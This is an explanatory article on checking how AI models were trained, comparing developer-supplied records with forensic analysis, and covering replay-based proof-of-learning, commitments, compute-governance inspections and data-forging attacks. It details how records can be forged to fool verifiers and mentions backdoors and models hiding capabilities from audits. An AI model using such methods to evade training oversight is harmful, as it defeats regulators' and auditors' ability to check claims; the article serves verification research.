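# Checking how an AI model was trained: a cooperating developer's records versus forensic study of the weights

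## Training histories and the two ways of checking them

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. The model's training history is everything that produced those numbers: the starting weights, the training data and its order, the objective, the settings, and any later modification. Developers often make claims about this history, for instance that they left out certain data or didn't copy another company's model. Someone who wants to test such a claim (the verifier) can do so in two ways. In cooperative verification, the developer (the prover) hands over records of the training run, and the verifier uses them to test the claim without assuming the records are true. In forensic reconstruction, the verifier tries to infer the history from the finished model without the developer's help.

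### What a training run does and what it leaves behind

At each step of training, the training program takes a batch of examples, measures how badly the current weights predict them (the loss), calculates which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, and moves each one slightly that way. Each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so the same examples in a different order give different weights.

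*K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives an unusually full account of such a run. It documents six language models, the largest of which has about 375 billion weights. The largest model's pretraining, the long stage that gives a model most of its knowledge, started from fresh initial weights and took 450,000 steps. Each step used about 34 million tokens (fragments of words), for a total of 15.1 trillion. The model then trained on a further 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text. Next, the team used reinforcement learning, in which five copies of the model attempted tasks in five domains, a program scored the outcomes, and training reinforced the behaviour that scored well. The team merged the five copies by combining their weights, which took minutes, and finished with fine-tuning, which is further training on demonstrations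 of the behaviour it wanted.

This history has branches and merges. The stage after pretraining began from the average of four checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, so that step changed the weights without using any data. When the loss jumped, the team often went back to a checkpoint and tried again. At one point, the run resumed from the same checkpoint more than forty times. The abandoned branches never entered the finished model, but they are in the logs, and a verifier has to tell them apart from the path that produced it.

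Across the six models, the team released 380 checkpoints, logs of 58 runs, 21.6 terabytes of pretraining data and the code. These records still have gaps. The team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps but usually kept only one per 5,000 steps, which for the largest model covers about 168 billion tokens of pretraining. For the later stages, it released the programs that generate the data, but a regenerated dataset may not match the original word for word. The declared record of a run (the data in order, the code and settings, and the saved checkpoints) is called a transcript, and the stretch between two consecutive checkpoints is called a segment.

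### A running example

Suppose a developer publishes a model and says it trained the model from scratch on a corpus with hazardous virology papers removed. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports on language models whose developers similarly filtered dual-use biology out of the pretraining data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls strict filtering the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Undoing this filtering takes orders of magnitude more fine-tuning than undoing safeguards added after pretraining.

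The declaration contains three claims. One is inclusion, meaning that the declared corpus went into the model. A verifier can test this document by document, and a sample is enough for a rough answer.

A developer may also claim to have excluded the virology papers from training. This claim covers the whole training history, so a complete and correct record of pretraining does not settle it if the developer later fine-tuned the model on the papers without disclosing it. The claim also depends on what counts as hazardous, so the verifier needs the list or filter that the developer used. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), a proposal for certifying training runs, includes exclusion queries as well as membership queries and treats a false claim to have withheld a sample as a separate attack.

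"From scratch" is a claim about a model's origin. A developer could take the weights of an older model trained on the papers, continue training on the clean corpus, and hand over flawless records of that continued training. Inclusion and exclusion would both hold for the declared run, but the model could still have the virology knowledge. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, can have a similar effect through the data. This is a significant concern because about 10 trillion tokens of the *K2-Horizon* pretraining data are synthetic.

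### Why not just test the model?

The verifier could ask the model questions about virology, which takes little effort and is the right check for many purposes. But a test covers a tiny share of the possible inputs, and Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a developer can hide a model's capabilities from this kind of audit. The worst case is a backdoor, where the model behaves normally until a rare trigger appears in the input. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) write in *OPEN-1B* that a few data points are enough to plant a backdoor, and that some biases are hard or impossible to detect without examining the specific domain they concern.

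Two models can also give the same answers for different reasons. For example, one might fail virology questions because its training data never included the relevant papers, while another fails because its developer fine-tuned it to refuse. They get the same score, but the knowledge should be much easier to recover from the second model. A defender of direct testing could fairly reply that the verifier can fine-tune both models and measure how quickly each learns to answer the questions. However, that test covers only the attacks the verifier thinks to try.

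Some claims concern the training process rather than the model's behaviour, such as whether a developer used copyrighted books, exceeded a legal limit on computing power or started from a rival's weights. Choi and colleagues note that knowing the training history helps an auditor target tests better. The tests are still necessary, because nobody can work out how a model will behave from its training data.

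### What the verifier holds

How far a verifier can get depends on what the developer hands over and on how much of it the verifier can believe.

| Situation | What the verifier holds | What the verifier can assume |
|---|---|---|
| Honest developer, open records | Ordered data, code, settings, logs, checkpoints, final weights | The records are true, apart from mistakes |
| Possibly dishonest developer, open records | The same kinds of file | Nothing about whether the records are true |
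| Weights only | Final weights, perhaps with a short description | Nothing about the history |
| Mixed case | A third party's own documents, or its own model and training records, plus access to the suspect model | The third party's records are true, if there is reason to trust it |

Checking an honest developer's records is mostly a search for errors. Cooperative verification is designed for a developer who may have falsified the records, so it needs tests that a dishonest developer would fail. Choi and colleagues assume that the prover lies only when it expects a high probability of getting away with it, so the verifier needs only a good enough chance of catching the lie. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer has full control of the training script, data pipeline, memory and storage.

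Developers often release a model's weights and little else. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) scored the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 criteria for disclosure about pretraining. The 27 open-weight releases met an average of 5.19 criteria, and none gave access to the training code. The 14 open-source releases averaged 16.07. Part of that gap exists by definition, because the availability of code and data counted toward the score and also determined a release's group. The scores measure only what developers documented, which may differ from what they did.

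In the mixed case, the suspect doesn't cooperate, but a third party has records. A publisher may hold the virology papers, including unpublished drafts, and test whether the model's behaviour shows signs of training on the published ones (membership inference). Another laboratory may suspect that the "from scratch" model began as a copy of its own, and it can compare the two sets of weights. The third party usually has an interest in the outcome, so its records need checking too.

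### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, called a hash. Changing one letter of the file changes the hash completely, and with a good hash function nobody knows how to construct two different files with the same hash. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) use hashes to tie claims about data, code, software versions and settings to one exact model file, so users can confirm that the claims are about the file they downloaded.

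A commitment is a published hash that lets someone check later whether data has changed. A developer can publish the hash of its corpus while keeping the corpus secret. If it later shows the corpus to a verifier, the verifier recomputes the hash and compares it with the published one. The developer usually mixes in a random number before hashing, so that outsiders cannot guess the content by hashing likely candidates.

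With a single hash for a whole corpus, checking one document would mean revealing all of them. A Merkle tree solves this. The developer hashes each document, hashes those hashes together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains, the root, which it publishes. To prove that a document is in the corpus, the developer shows the neighbouring hashes on the path up to the root, about 27 of them for 100 million documents. If the tree keeps its entries in a fixed order, the developer can also prove that a document is absent by showing that the place where it would belong does not contain it. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, tested such a scheme for training data and found that committing to 100 million entries took 96 seconds, while proving or checking a single entry took tens of microseconds. *SciCheck* (2026) applies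 the same structure to checkpoints, with one root for each pass over the data.

These proofs don't show what the developer trained on. The developer can commit to the clean corpus and train on the dirty one, and every proof will still verify. Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs are meaningful only once the verifier knows that the commitment matches the data used in the run. A proof of absence also covers only exact bytes, so a virology paper with different line breaks would count as a different document.

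### Rounding and chance

The obvious way to check that a record belongs to a model is to run the training again and compare the results, but rounding complicates the comparison. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 100 and 0.4 first, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

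Graphics processors split long sums across thousands of parallel lanes, and as Donaghy and colleagues explain, different hardware combines the partial sums in different orders, so the results can differ. Each training step contains a huge number of such sums and builds on the last, so the differences can grow large. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing one bit of the starting weights leads to a vastly different final model. Software can avoid this noise by fixing the order of the sums, though this makes it somewhat slower. Choi and colleagues still treated the noise as unavoidable in 2023, but *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the training software of DeepSeek-V4, a frontier model, as deterministic from end to end.

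If the order is not fixed, two honest runs of the same step will differ slightly. This difference is called the reproduction error, and the verifier has to choose how much of it to tolerate. A tolerance that is too tight will produce false positives, in which the verifier accuses honest developers, and one that is too loose leaves room for cheating.

Tests on a finished model face the same trade-off, and their results are often reported as a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the suspicion were false. Suppose the publisher has 20 pairs of similar papers, one published and one unreleased in each pair, and the model's loss is lower on the published paper in 18 of them. If neither paper in any pair had been used in training and the papers were otherwise alike, each pair would be like a coin toss, and the probability of 18 or more such results out of 20 would be about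 0.0002. This p-value is not the probability that the developer is innocent. A verifier who acts on every p-value below 0.01 should expect to accuse about ten of every thousand innocent developers it tests.

### Checking rules on large training runs

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) combines many of these pieces into a proposed system that governments could use to enforce rules on large training runs, at home or under a treaty. The rules might limit the total computing power, the kind of data, the share of reinforcement learning or the capabilities of the resulting model.

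In this design, firmware on each specialised AI chip copies, at random moments, the part of the weights in the chip's memory and records a hash of it. The developer keeps a transcript of every run, and for each recorded hash it must produce a transcript that accounts for those weights. Governments track who owns the chips so that inspectors can pick some at random, read their logs and look for tampering. To protect trade secrets, the developer first hands over only hashes of its transcripts, then later reveals the transcripts themselves inside an isolated computing cluster that both sides trust.

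The number of chips inspectors need to visit depends on the fraction q of the developer's chips that carry evidence of the forbidden run. The chance that s random inspections all miss it is (1 − q)^s, so catching the run with probability p takes s ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q) inspections. In one of Shavit's cases, a run of about 10^25 operations, which would occupy 314 Nvidia H100 chips for a year, is hidden among 100,000 chips. If each chip logs a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95% of the chips in the run will have logged one within a month. That makes q about 0.3%, and 771 inspections a year give a 90% chance of detection. For a run thirteen times larger, 60 inspections a year are enough.

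The design does not cover small runs or the many chips already sold without the necessary security features, and the firmware has no simple way to tell AI training from, say, climate modelling. The hardest problem is that a developer might construct a false transcript that ends in the right weights (forging). Shavit suggests making this harder by having the developer commit to its data and settings before training starts, when it cannot yet know which weights the chips will record. That suits pretraining, where the data exists beforehand, but it is not obvious how to extend it to reinforcement learning in which the model's own attempts become the data. Even with a commitment, the verifier must still establish that the declared data produced the recorded weights, and repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original. Shavit looked to proof-of-learning, a method that repeats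 only selected segments, but left open how to make it reliable against a developer who knows the true history and can use more compute on a fake than on the run itself.

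## Replaying parts of a declared training run

Proof-of-learning began as a way to settle disputes over who owns a model. A thief who copies a company's weights can claim to have trained them, but has no record of how the weights changed during training. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed that developers keep such a record and that a trusted verifier, such as a court, use it to replay, or re-run, parts of the training. Someone who pays others to do part of a training job can also use the method to check that they did the work.

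### What the developer logs and the verifier re-runs

The developer saves a checkpoint every k steps. For every step, it also logs which examples were in the batch, a hash of those examples, and the settings, including the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. It then signs the record and publishes an encrypted copy with a timestamp, so that a thief who copies the record can't claim to have had it first. The hashes prevent the developer from inventing suitable data once the verifier asks to see it.

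The verifier first checks the starting weights. Developers usually draw these at random from a standard distribution, so a statistical test can compare each layer's values with that distribution. In experiments by Jia and colleagues, one image classifier failed this test after an average of seven training steps and another after a single step, when both were still barely better than guessing. If a run started from an existing model, the developer has to supply a record for that model too.

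Next, the verifier measures the distance between each pair of consecutive checkpoints. In each epoch (one full pass through the data), it picks the Q pairs that are farthest apart. For each pair, it loads the first checkpoint, trains for k steps on the logged data, and measures how far the result is from the second checkpoint. Jia and colleagues chose the largest distances because honest training tends to move the weights in small steps, while a forger who patches a record together is likely to leave a large jump between two checkpoints.

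A segment passes if the replay ends close enough to the recorded checkpoint. The threshold has to be larger than the noise between honest runs and smaller than the distance between two separately trained models. Jia and colleagues measured both for a small image classifier that they trained for 78,000 steps. When they replayed one step at a time, the error was about 0.1% of the distance between separate models. When they replayed the whole run, with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order, the error was about 96% of that distance. A verifier therefore has to replay short segments, each starting from a recorded checkpoint, rather than repeat the whole run and compare the end points.

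Replaying parts of a run takes less compute than training, but still a substantial amount. With a checkpoint every 100 steps and one interval between checkpoints replayed per epoch of 390 steps, the verifier would repeat about a quarter of the run.

### A stricter definition

Jia and colleagues considered only forgers who spend less than honest training would cost. That makes sense for theft, because a thief who spends as much as the owner did gains nothing by stealing. It doesn't fit a developer who wants to hide that it trained on virology papers, because a convincing fake might be worth more to it than the cost of training.

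Choi and colleagues therefore define a stricter goal, proof-of-training-data. A protocol consists of a procedure that the developer follows while training and a test that the verifier applies afterwards. It has to meet two requirements:

- If the developer reports the true data, the test accepts the record with probability at least 1 − δ₁, whatever the rounding noise and the verifier's random choices.
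- If the developer reports any other dataset, the test rejects the record with probability at least 1 − δ₂. This has to hold against every adversary with a feasible amount of computing power, even one that starts with the true data, settings, checkpoints and final weights.

Both δ₁ and δ₂ should be far below one half. To meet the second requirement, a protocol needs faithfulness and uniqueness. Faithfulness, which replay tests, means the verifier can detect checkpoints that could not have come from training on the declared data. Uniqueness means the developer cannot find a second dataset on which honest training would produce the same weights.

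No known protocol satisfies this definition, and Choi and colleagues present their own methods as heuristics. They also acknowledge that any test that uses much less compute than training will almost certainly fail to detect a record that misstates only a few data points.

### Measuring the reproduction error

The original scheme used a single threshold for the whole run. Choi and colleagues use a measure that adjusts to each segment. Let A be the checkpoint at the start of the segment, B the recorded checkpoint at the end, and B′ the weights that the verifier gets by training from A on the declared data. The reproduction error is

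e = ‖B′ − B‖ / [ (‖B′ − A‖ + ‖B − A‖) / 2 ]

The double bars stand for the straight-line distance between two sets of weights, which is the square root of the sum of their squared differences. The top of the fraction is how far apart the replay and the record end, and the bottom is the average distance the two moved from their common starting point. If the recorded run moved 10 units, the replay moved 10.2 and they ended 0.5 units apart, then e is 0.5 / 10.1, or about 5%.

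The gap is divided by the movement because weights move much further in some parts of training than in others, so the same gap can be harmless in one segment and suspicious in another. The error has a maximum of 2, which it reaches when the weights move in opposite directions in the replay and the record, or when they move in only one of the two.

Rounding noise makes B′ slightly different in each replay. A segment counts as reproducible if Pr(e < ε) > 1 − δ, meaning all but a small fraction δ of replays would end within the tolerance ε. The verifier can choose ε by running the declared segment several times and measuring how widely the results scatter. If the recorded checkpoint is well outside that scatter, Choi and colleagues recommend more replays before drawing a conclusion. When the developer used a different kind of chip, the scatter should include runs on that kind too, because otherwise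 an honest developer could fail the check.

The verifier may not have such chips. Choi and colleagues suggest that it could ask the developer to re-run the chosen segment and save checkpoints more often. The verifier would then pick a piece of that segment, and the two could repeat the process until the piece was small enough for the verifier to replay.

### How many segments to replay

Suppose the verifier replays each step with probability p, and a replay always exposes a falsified step. If the developer falsified m steps, the probability of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^m. With p = 1% and 250 falsified steps, the probability is 1 − 0.99^250, or about 92%. With one falsified step, it is 1%. To catch a single falsified step 90% of the time, the verifier would have to replay 90% of the run.

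In practice, the verifier samples segments rather than individual steps, because it needs a checkpoint at each end. The chance of detecting falsified steps therefore depends on how they are spread across segments. If the *K2-Horizon* team had kept every checkpoint it saved while pretraining its largest model, there would be about 1,800 segments of 250 steps each, and a verifier that could replay 1% of the run could check 18 of them. If all 250 falsified steps were in one segment, the chance of picking it would be 1%, compared with 92% when sampling individual steps. If they were in 250 different segments, the chance of picking at least one of those segments would be about 93%, but a single false step among 250 might not stand out from the rounding noise.

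A verifier can improve these odds by looking for suspicious segments first. One way that takes little compute is to plot the distance between the weights of consecutive checkpoints. If a developer secretly trained on extra data in one segment, the weights will usually have moved further there than in neighbouring segments. Under Choi and colleagues' protocol, the verifier replays the outliers on this weight-change plot, along with segments where the loss on held-out data jumps and segments that fail low-compute memorization tests. The verifier also replays some segments chosen at random, because extra data in every segment would raise the whole plot and leave no outliers.

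### Extra data in a GPT-2 run

Choi and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights. They trained it on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saved 18 checkpoints, one every 1,000 steps. Then they simulated a developer who adds undeclared data to the first, tenth or last segment. The addition was either 50% more text from the same source or 5% more from GitHub, which hosts computer code. They repeated the experiment with four random seeds.

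The weight-change plot had a visible spike at the altered segment. When the researchers replayed that segment on the declared data alone, the result was further from the recorded checkpoint than honest replays were from one another. The verifier can run both checks without knowing what the extra data was for. This makes replay useful for supporting claims that certain data was not used. If the declared corpus alone reproduces the recorded weights, the segment is unlikely to have included a large hidden collection of virology papers. A memorization test showed no difference, because the verifier could apply it only to documents that the developer had declared.

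The researchers also tried a smaller addition, about 3% more text from the same source, in one of the 143 training segments of a 70-million-weight Pythia model. Replay still distinguished the altered segments from the unaltered ones. The plot seems to have been less reliable, since they report a visible spike only for the segment in the middle of training.

These are still large additions. A GPT-2 segment contained about 490 million tokens, so 5% is about 25 million, or 2,500 virology papers if each has 10,000 tokens. Choi and colleagues write that their defences would miss a modest amount of data in a few segments, and that they cannot yet detect copyright violations or backdoors, which may involve very little data. Small direct edits to the weights can also escape detection.

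A developer could also disguise a larger addition by replacing some of the declared data with the secret data, so that the weights move a normal distance, or by secretly lowering the learning rate in that segment to shrink the spike. Replaying the segment should still reveal a large discrepancy, but the plot would no longer give the verifier a reason to choose it.

### How forgers beat the original scheme

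The first successful forgery, described in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021), exploited the tolerance for noise. The thief has the final weights and needs a plausible path to them from a random start. The thief draws random values from the standard distribution, then puts the largest where the stolen model has its largest weight, the second largest where it has its second largest, and so on. The resulting starting weights are fairly close to the stolen ones, and they pass the statistical test because the test measures only the overall distribution of values.

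The thief then divides the line between the two models into intervals shorter than the verifier's threshold and records the points along it as checkpoints. Finally, the thief alters the training images, too slightly for a person to notice, until the model learns almost nothing from them. When the verifier replays a segment, the weights barely change, so they stay within the threshold of the next checkpoint and the segment passes, although no training took place in it. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, Zhang and colleagues could forge a run of 1,000 to 4,000 steps that passed the test and took less time than honest training.

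All seven researchers who proposed the original scheme contributed to a follow-up, *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022). They found that Zhang and colleagues' attack worked only with a long interval between checkpoints and a loose threshold, both of which the verifier controls. On a harder set of images, the attack failed when they reduced both the interval and the threshold tenfold. They also found a much simpler attack, in which the forger declares a learning rate close to zero. The weights then barely change whatever the data is, so the forger doesn't need to alter any images. This attack takes almost no computation, and it passed even when the verifier replayed every segment.

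Another of their attacks exploited the rule for choosing segments. If the verifier always replays the five segments with the largest weight changes in each epoch, the forger can do five segments of real training at a high learning rate and make up the rest.

The learning-rate attack is especially serious for claims about training data. Under this attack the data has no effect on the outcome, so a developer who had trained on the virology papers could list the clean corpus instead. A verifier who read the settings might well notice a learning rate near zero, but the replay itself would not detect the substitution.

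In practice, a verifier can address both weaknesses by choosing segments at random and scaling the tolerance to how far the weights move. In Choi and colleagues' formula, a replay whose weights stay still while the recorded weights move gets an error of 2, the worst possible score. Fang and colleagues propose a similar rule, which requires the gap between the replay and the record to be smaller than the shorter of their two movements. This also keeps the angle between the movements below 60 degrees. In their tests, the rule stopped every attack known at the time.

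### Why a proof of security is difficult

Researchers would need a much better understanding of training to prove that no future attack will work. Fang and colleagues attribute the difficulty to several open problems, including the noise. They prove that each step has a tightest threshold that still accepts a chosen share of honest runs, but nobody knows how to calculate it, because the noise depends on the hardware, the software and the stage of training. This problem largely disappears if the developer's software can repeat every step bit for bit.

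A verifier who replays only a small sample of the segments would also need to choose segments whose correctness guarantees that the rest are correct. No one knows how to choose them, and such a subset may not exist.

The hardest question is whether knowing the final weights reduces the computation needed to construct a valid training path that ends at them. In simple problems such as linear regression, training leads to the same best solution from any starting point, so a thief could reach the stolen weights just by training. Neural networks have many good solutions, and Fang and colleagues found no practical way to steer a new run towards a particular one, but they could not prove that it is impossible. Even such a proof would not satisfy Choi and colleagues' definition, because it would show only that forging a record takes at least as much computation as training, and a developer with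 something to hide may be willing to use that much.

Given these gaps, Fang and colleagues recommend relying more on cryptography, for example by extending the commitments beyond the data to other parts of the record.

### Recovering data from the checkpoints

*Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach to forged records, based on how much information the weights' path through training contains about the data. A forged path should contain less than an honest one because it is determined by something other than the data, such as a straight line to the stolen model or a hidden term in the training program that pulls the weights towards it. The paper proves a version of this claim using mutual information, a measure of how much can be learned about one quantity from another.

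One test tries to reconstruct plausible training data from the recorded checkpoints, so the developer doesn't have to reveal the real data. The verifier trains one of the checkpoints on a set of artificial images and compares the result with a later checkpoint. It adjusts the images to reduce the difference and repeats this 300 times. Then it trains new models from scratch on the finished images and measures their accuracy on real test images. When several parties claim the same model, the verifier accepts the record whose images produce the most accurate models.

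Chang and colleagues tested this on three kinds of image classifier and two datasets, with seven forged records in each setting. With the largest sets of artificial images (500 or 1,000, depending on the dataset), the honest record's accuracy was always higher, at 1.07 to 1.41 times that of the best forgery. With smaller sets, a forgery often scored higher. In one setting with 100 images, the honest record reached only 0.54 times the accuracy of the best forgery, so the verifier would have named a thief as the model's owner.

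The proof assumes that forgers want to use less computation than honest training takes, and that they can do so only by using the stolen model. The test also needs rival records to compare, but a verifier checking a single developer's claim about virology papers would have only one record. The artificial images show whether the data as a whole was realistic, not whether a few documents were missing from the declaration. Chang and colleagues have not yet applied the method to large language models, which would take much more computation.

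### Making cheating unprofitable

A verifier may not need to catch every lie if the developer can expect to lose more than it gains by lying. Suppose the verifier catches a lie with probability q, and the developer loses L if it is caught and gains G if it isn't. The expected loss is greater than the expected gain when qL is greater than (1 − q)G. If q is 1%, the penalty has to be more than 99 times the gain.

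*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) builds on this idea with a scheme for networks in which strangers earn rewards for training models. The scheme prescribes the trainer's random seeds, and the verifier replays randomly chosen stages of the run. The prescribed seeds fix the random choices in training, so the verifier doesn't need the large tolerance that earlier forgers exploited. Different machines can still round numbers differently, so Zhao and colleagues suggest high-precision arithmetic and a very small tolerance.

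The amount of checking grows very slowly with the length of the run. For a run of E epochs, the verifier's work as a share of training is at most proportional to (log E)/E. If trainers put down a deposit about as large as the reward, this share falls to 1/E, so a run ten times as long needs roughly the same amount of checking.

The guarantee works because the cheater's motive is to save computation. Skipping half the training saves a lot of computation but falsifies many stages, so random checks are likely to catch it, while skipping one stage will probably go undetected but saves very little. A developer who hides virology papers has a different motive, because a small amount of data in a single segment could be very valuable to them. The penalty would have to be large enough to outweigh that gain even when the chance of detection is around 1%.

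## Different histories that end in the same weights

A verifier with unlimited computing power could replay every segment of a declared run and find no errors, but it would learn only that the declared data could have produced the published weights. The developer might have produced them another way, because different training histories can end in the same weights.

In the simplest example, a developer trains a model on the virology papers, then hands over a record that lists the finished weights as the starting weights, with no training afterward. Choi and colleagues use this case to show that a record is easy to fake unless the rules limit which training runs are acceptable.

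Proof-of-learning's checks on starting weights would catch this, but the developer can still report its real starting weights and all its real checkpoints and lie only about the data.

### Swapping one batch for another

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, introduced this lie under the name forging. It works because a training step updates the weights using only the average of the gradients in its batch. An example's gradient is the change in the weights that would best reduce the loss on that example. Two batches with no example in common can have nearly the same average gradient, and so move the weights in almost the same way.

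A developer who wants to deny using a document can falsify the record of every step whose batch contained it. For each step, the developer finds a batch without the document that has nearly the same average gradient and records that batch instead, leaving the checkpoints unchanged. When the verifier replays the step on the replacement batch, the result is close to the recorded checkpoint.

Thudi and colleagues compare the model to a castle built from borrowed Lego bricks, and the training record to an album of photographs taken during the building. Someone who steals the castle has to invent the whole album, while the builder already has one and only needs to repaint a few bricks in a few photographs. Proof-of-learning was a defence against people who steal models, so it offers much less protection against a dishonest developer.

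To find a replacement batch, they drew many random batches from the rest of the dataset, calculated where each would have moved the weights, and kept the one that came closest to the recorded checkpoint. They tried this on LeNet-5, a small network that recognises handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000 images, the forged step ended about 10⁻⁶ from the real checkpoint. When they drew replacements from only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images, the error was still below 10⁻⁴, which suggests that a developer could deny having used most of its dataset. The method needs one gradient calculation for each random batch tried, repeated for every step at which the document appeared, which is far less work than retraining if only a handful of documents are being replaced.

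### Why large batches help the forger

Thudi and colleagues also prove that forgeries exist whenever the developer can make its batches large enough. Suppose the gradient of a randomly drawn example has average μ and total variance σ². The average gradient of b such examples has the same average, but its variance is only σ²/b. By Chebyshev's inequality, a standard bound on how often a random quantity strays from its average,

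Pr(distance from μ ≥ ε) ≤ σ² / (bε²)

If σ is 1, ε is 0.01 and the batch has a million examples, this probability is at most 1%. Two batches drawn from the same source will then usually both be within 0.01 of μ, and so within 0.02 of each other. For any tolerance above zero, the developer can make the probability of a match as close to 1 as they like, even over a whole run, by using large enough batches.

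The proof works only if both datasets come from the same source. It covers a developer who swaps some web pages for others, but not one who swaps a batch of only virology papers for a batch of cooking recipes, because the two batches' averages may be far apart. But a single virology paper in a very large batch of ordinary text hardly affects the average, so it is easy to replace.

A document with so little effect on a step may still be worth hiding, because the developer may have used it at many steps, and small differences in the weights can grow as training continues.

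### Claims to have removed data

Forging matters most for unlearning, which is the removal of particular data's influence from a trained model, for example after a person asks a company to delete their records. In exact unlearning, the developer retrains the model without the data. In approximate unlearning, the developer adjusts the existing weights to bring them close to what retraining would have produced.

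If a forged record exists, training without the data could have produced the original weights. Under the definition used in approximate unlearning, the developer could therefore leave the weights unchanged and claim success. Exact unlearning has a similar problem, because the developer can edit the old record and present it as the record of a new run. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a developer can make an auditable claim only about the procedure it followed, and that outsiders need some way to check that claim.

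A developer could also use a forged record to deny having trained on particular data. If a publisher uses membership inference to argue that a model was trained on its paper, the developer could respond with a record in which the paper never appears.

Checking the model's answers instead doesn't solve the problem. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) faked unlearning in image classifiers in two ways. When the request was to forget a whole class of images, they retrained only the classifier's final layer. When the request was to forget individual images, they left the model unchanged and added a filter that recognised those images and returned the kind of answer the model gives for images it has never seen. On average, the fakes deceived output-only verifiers 97.0% of the time for classes and 97.7% for individual images.

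Zhou and colleagues propose comparing the internal activity of the original model and the supposedly unlearned one, both on the data to be forgotten and on similar data that the developer was allowed to keep. The test rejected more than 99% of their fakes. It should also expose a developer who forged a record and left the weights alone, since the two models' internal activity would be identical. However, the verifier needs the original model, and a positive result shows only that the model now processes the data differently, not that the developer retrained without it.

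### How much error should a verifier accept?

*Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues, 2023) gives conditions that a verifier can check efficiently at a given checkpoint and that, if they hold, prove the step unforgeable. Baluta and colleagues disagreed with Thudi and colleagues, who had assumed that rounding forces the verifier to accept some error. In a talk on the work, Baluta calls such a step collision-resistant, a term usually applied to hash functions, because no two training samples give the same update. The conditions held at every checkpoint the researchers sampled, including some that earlier methods had classed as forgeable. The researchers also found that the small errors in forged steps grow during training and lead to noticeably different final models.

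The disagreement comes from the definition of forgery. Baluta and colleagues count a step as forged only if the match is exact. They argue that a verifier with the original random seeds, software and hardware should get exactly the recorded result, so any difference is evidence of cheating.

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, call it unrealistic to demand this every time, because the verifier often won't have the original hardware. They propose instead that a forgery succeeds if its error is about as small as the error from honest replay, which earlier work on forging had not measured.

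They measured it on four networks: one for tabular data with 1,601 weights, LeNet for handwritten digits with about 62,000, a transformer for film reviews with about 658,000, and an image classifier called VGGmini with 5.7 million. They recorded every step of training, recomputed each step ten times and noted the largest distance from the recorded checkpoint. Honest replays differed mainly because of auto-tuning, in which the software times the available methods for each calculation and picks the fastest. Different methods can add numbers in a different order.

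Then they ran the published forging attacks on the same training records. The results depended heavily on the number format. The standard format, float32, uses 32 bits for each number. Mixed-precision training is faster because it does some of the computation in a 16-bit format, either float16 or the coarser bfloat16.

| Number format | Largest honest error | Error when forging a whole batch | Error when forging one example |
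|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | From about 10⁻⁸ (LeNet) to 10⁻⁶ (transformer) | At least 10,000 times the honest error | From about 10 to nearly 100,000 times |
| float16 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7 × 10⁻⁵ | At least 10,000 times | Varies widely during training |
| bfloat16 | 7 × 10⁻⁵ to 6 × 10⁻⁴ | About 100 times | About the same, or up to 10 times |

A verifier who has measured the honest error should therefore easily catch someone who replaces whole batches. Replacing a single example is harder to detect, and in bfloat16 some of these forgeries are close to ordinary noise. The attacks worked best on examples that the model already predicted well, because these have small gradients and the forger can replace them with other examples that also have small gradients. Good replacements are rare early in training, when losses are high. This makes forgery harder when training passes over the data many times,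 because the forger has to replace every appearance of the example, including the early ones.

Language-model pretraining makes forgery easier in some ways. Developers commonly use 16-bit or even coarser formats, and most documents appear only a few times. The batches are also huge. A 10,000-token virology paper would make up about 0.03% of a 34-million-token *K2-Horizon* batch. But a model tends to predict a paper poorly the first time it trains on it, which makes the paper's gradient larger and harder to match. Suliman and colleagues tested nothing close to this size, so we can't tell from their results which effect is stronger.

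Differences in hardware make the tolerance even harder to choose. When Suliman and colleagues trained and replayed LeNet on the same graphics card, the error was about 10⁻⁸, but it rose to about 10⁻⁷ when they replayed the training on a different type of card. A tolerance that suits one card would therefore reject honest runs from the other, and a looser one might let some forgeries pass.

They also tested the zero-error approach by switching off auto-tuning. Replay on the same card then matched the record exactly, as Baluta and colleagues said it should, but across the two cards the error was about 10⁻⁶, larger than with auto-tuning on. The two groups agree that exact replay is possible but disagree about how often a verifier will have the right equipment. *OVIG* (2026), a proposal for checking outsourced training, takes the sceptical view that bit-for-bit replay is difficult to deploy in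 optimised training systems, because the necessary changes can raise costs or alter the training environment. But deterministic training software like DeepSeek-V4's makes requiring an exact match more practical than it was in 2023.

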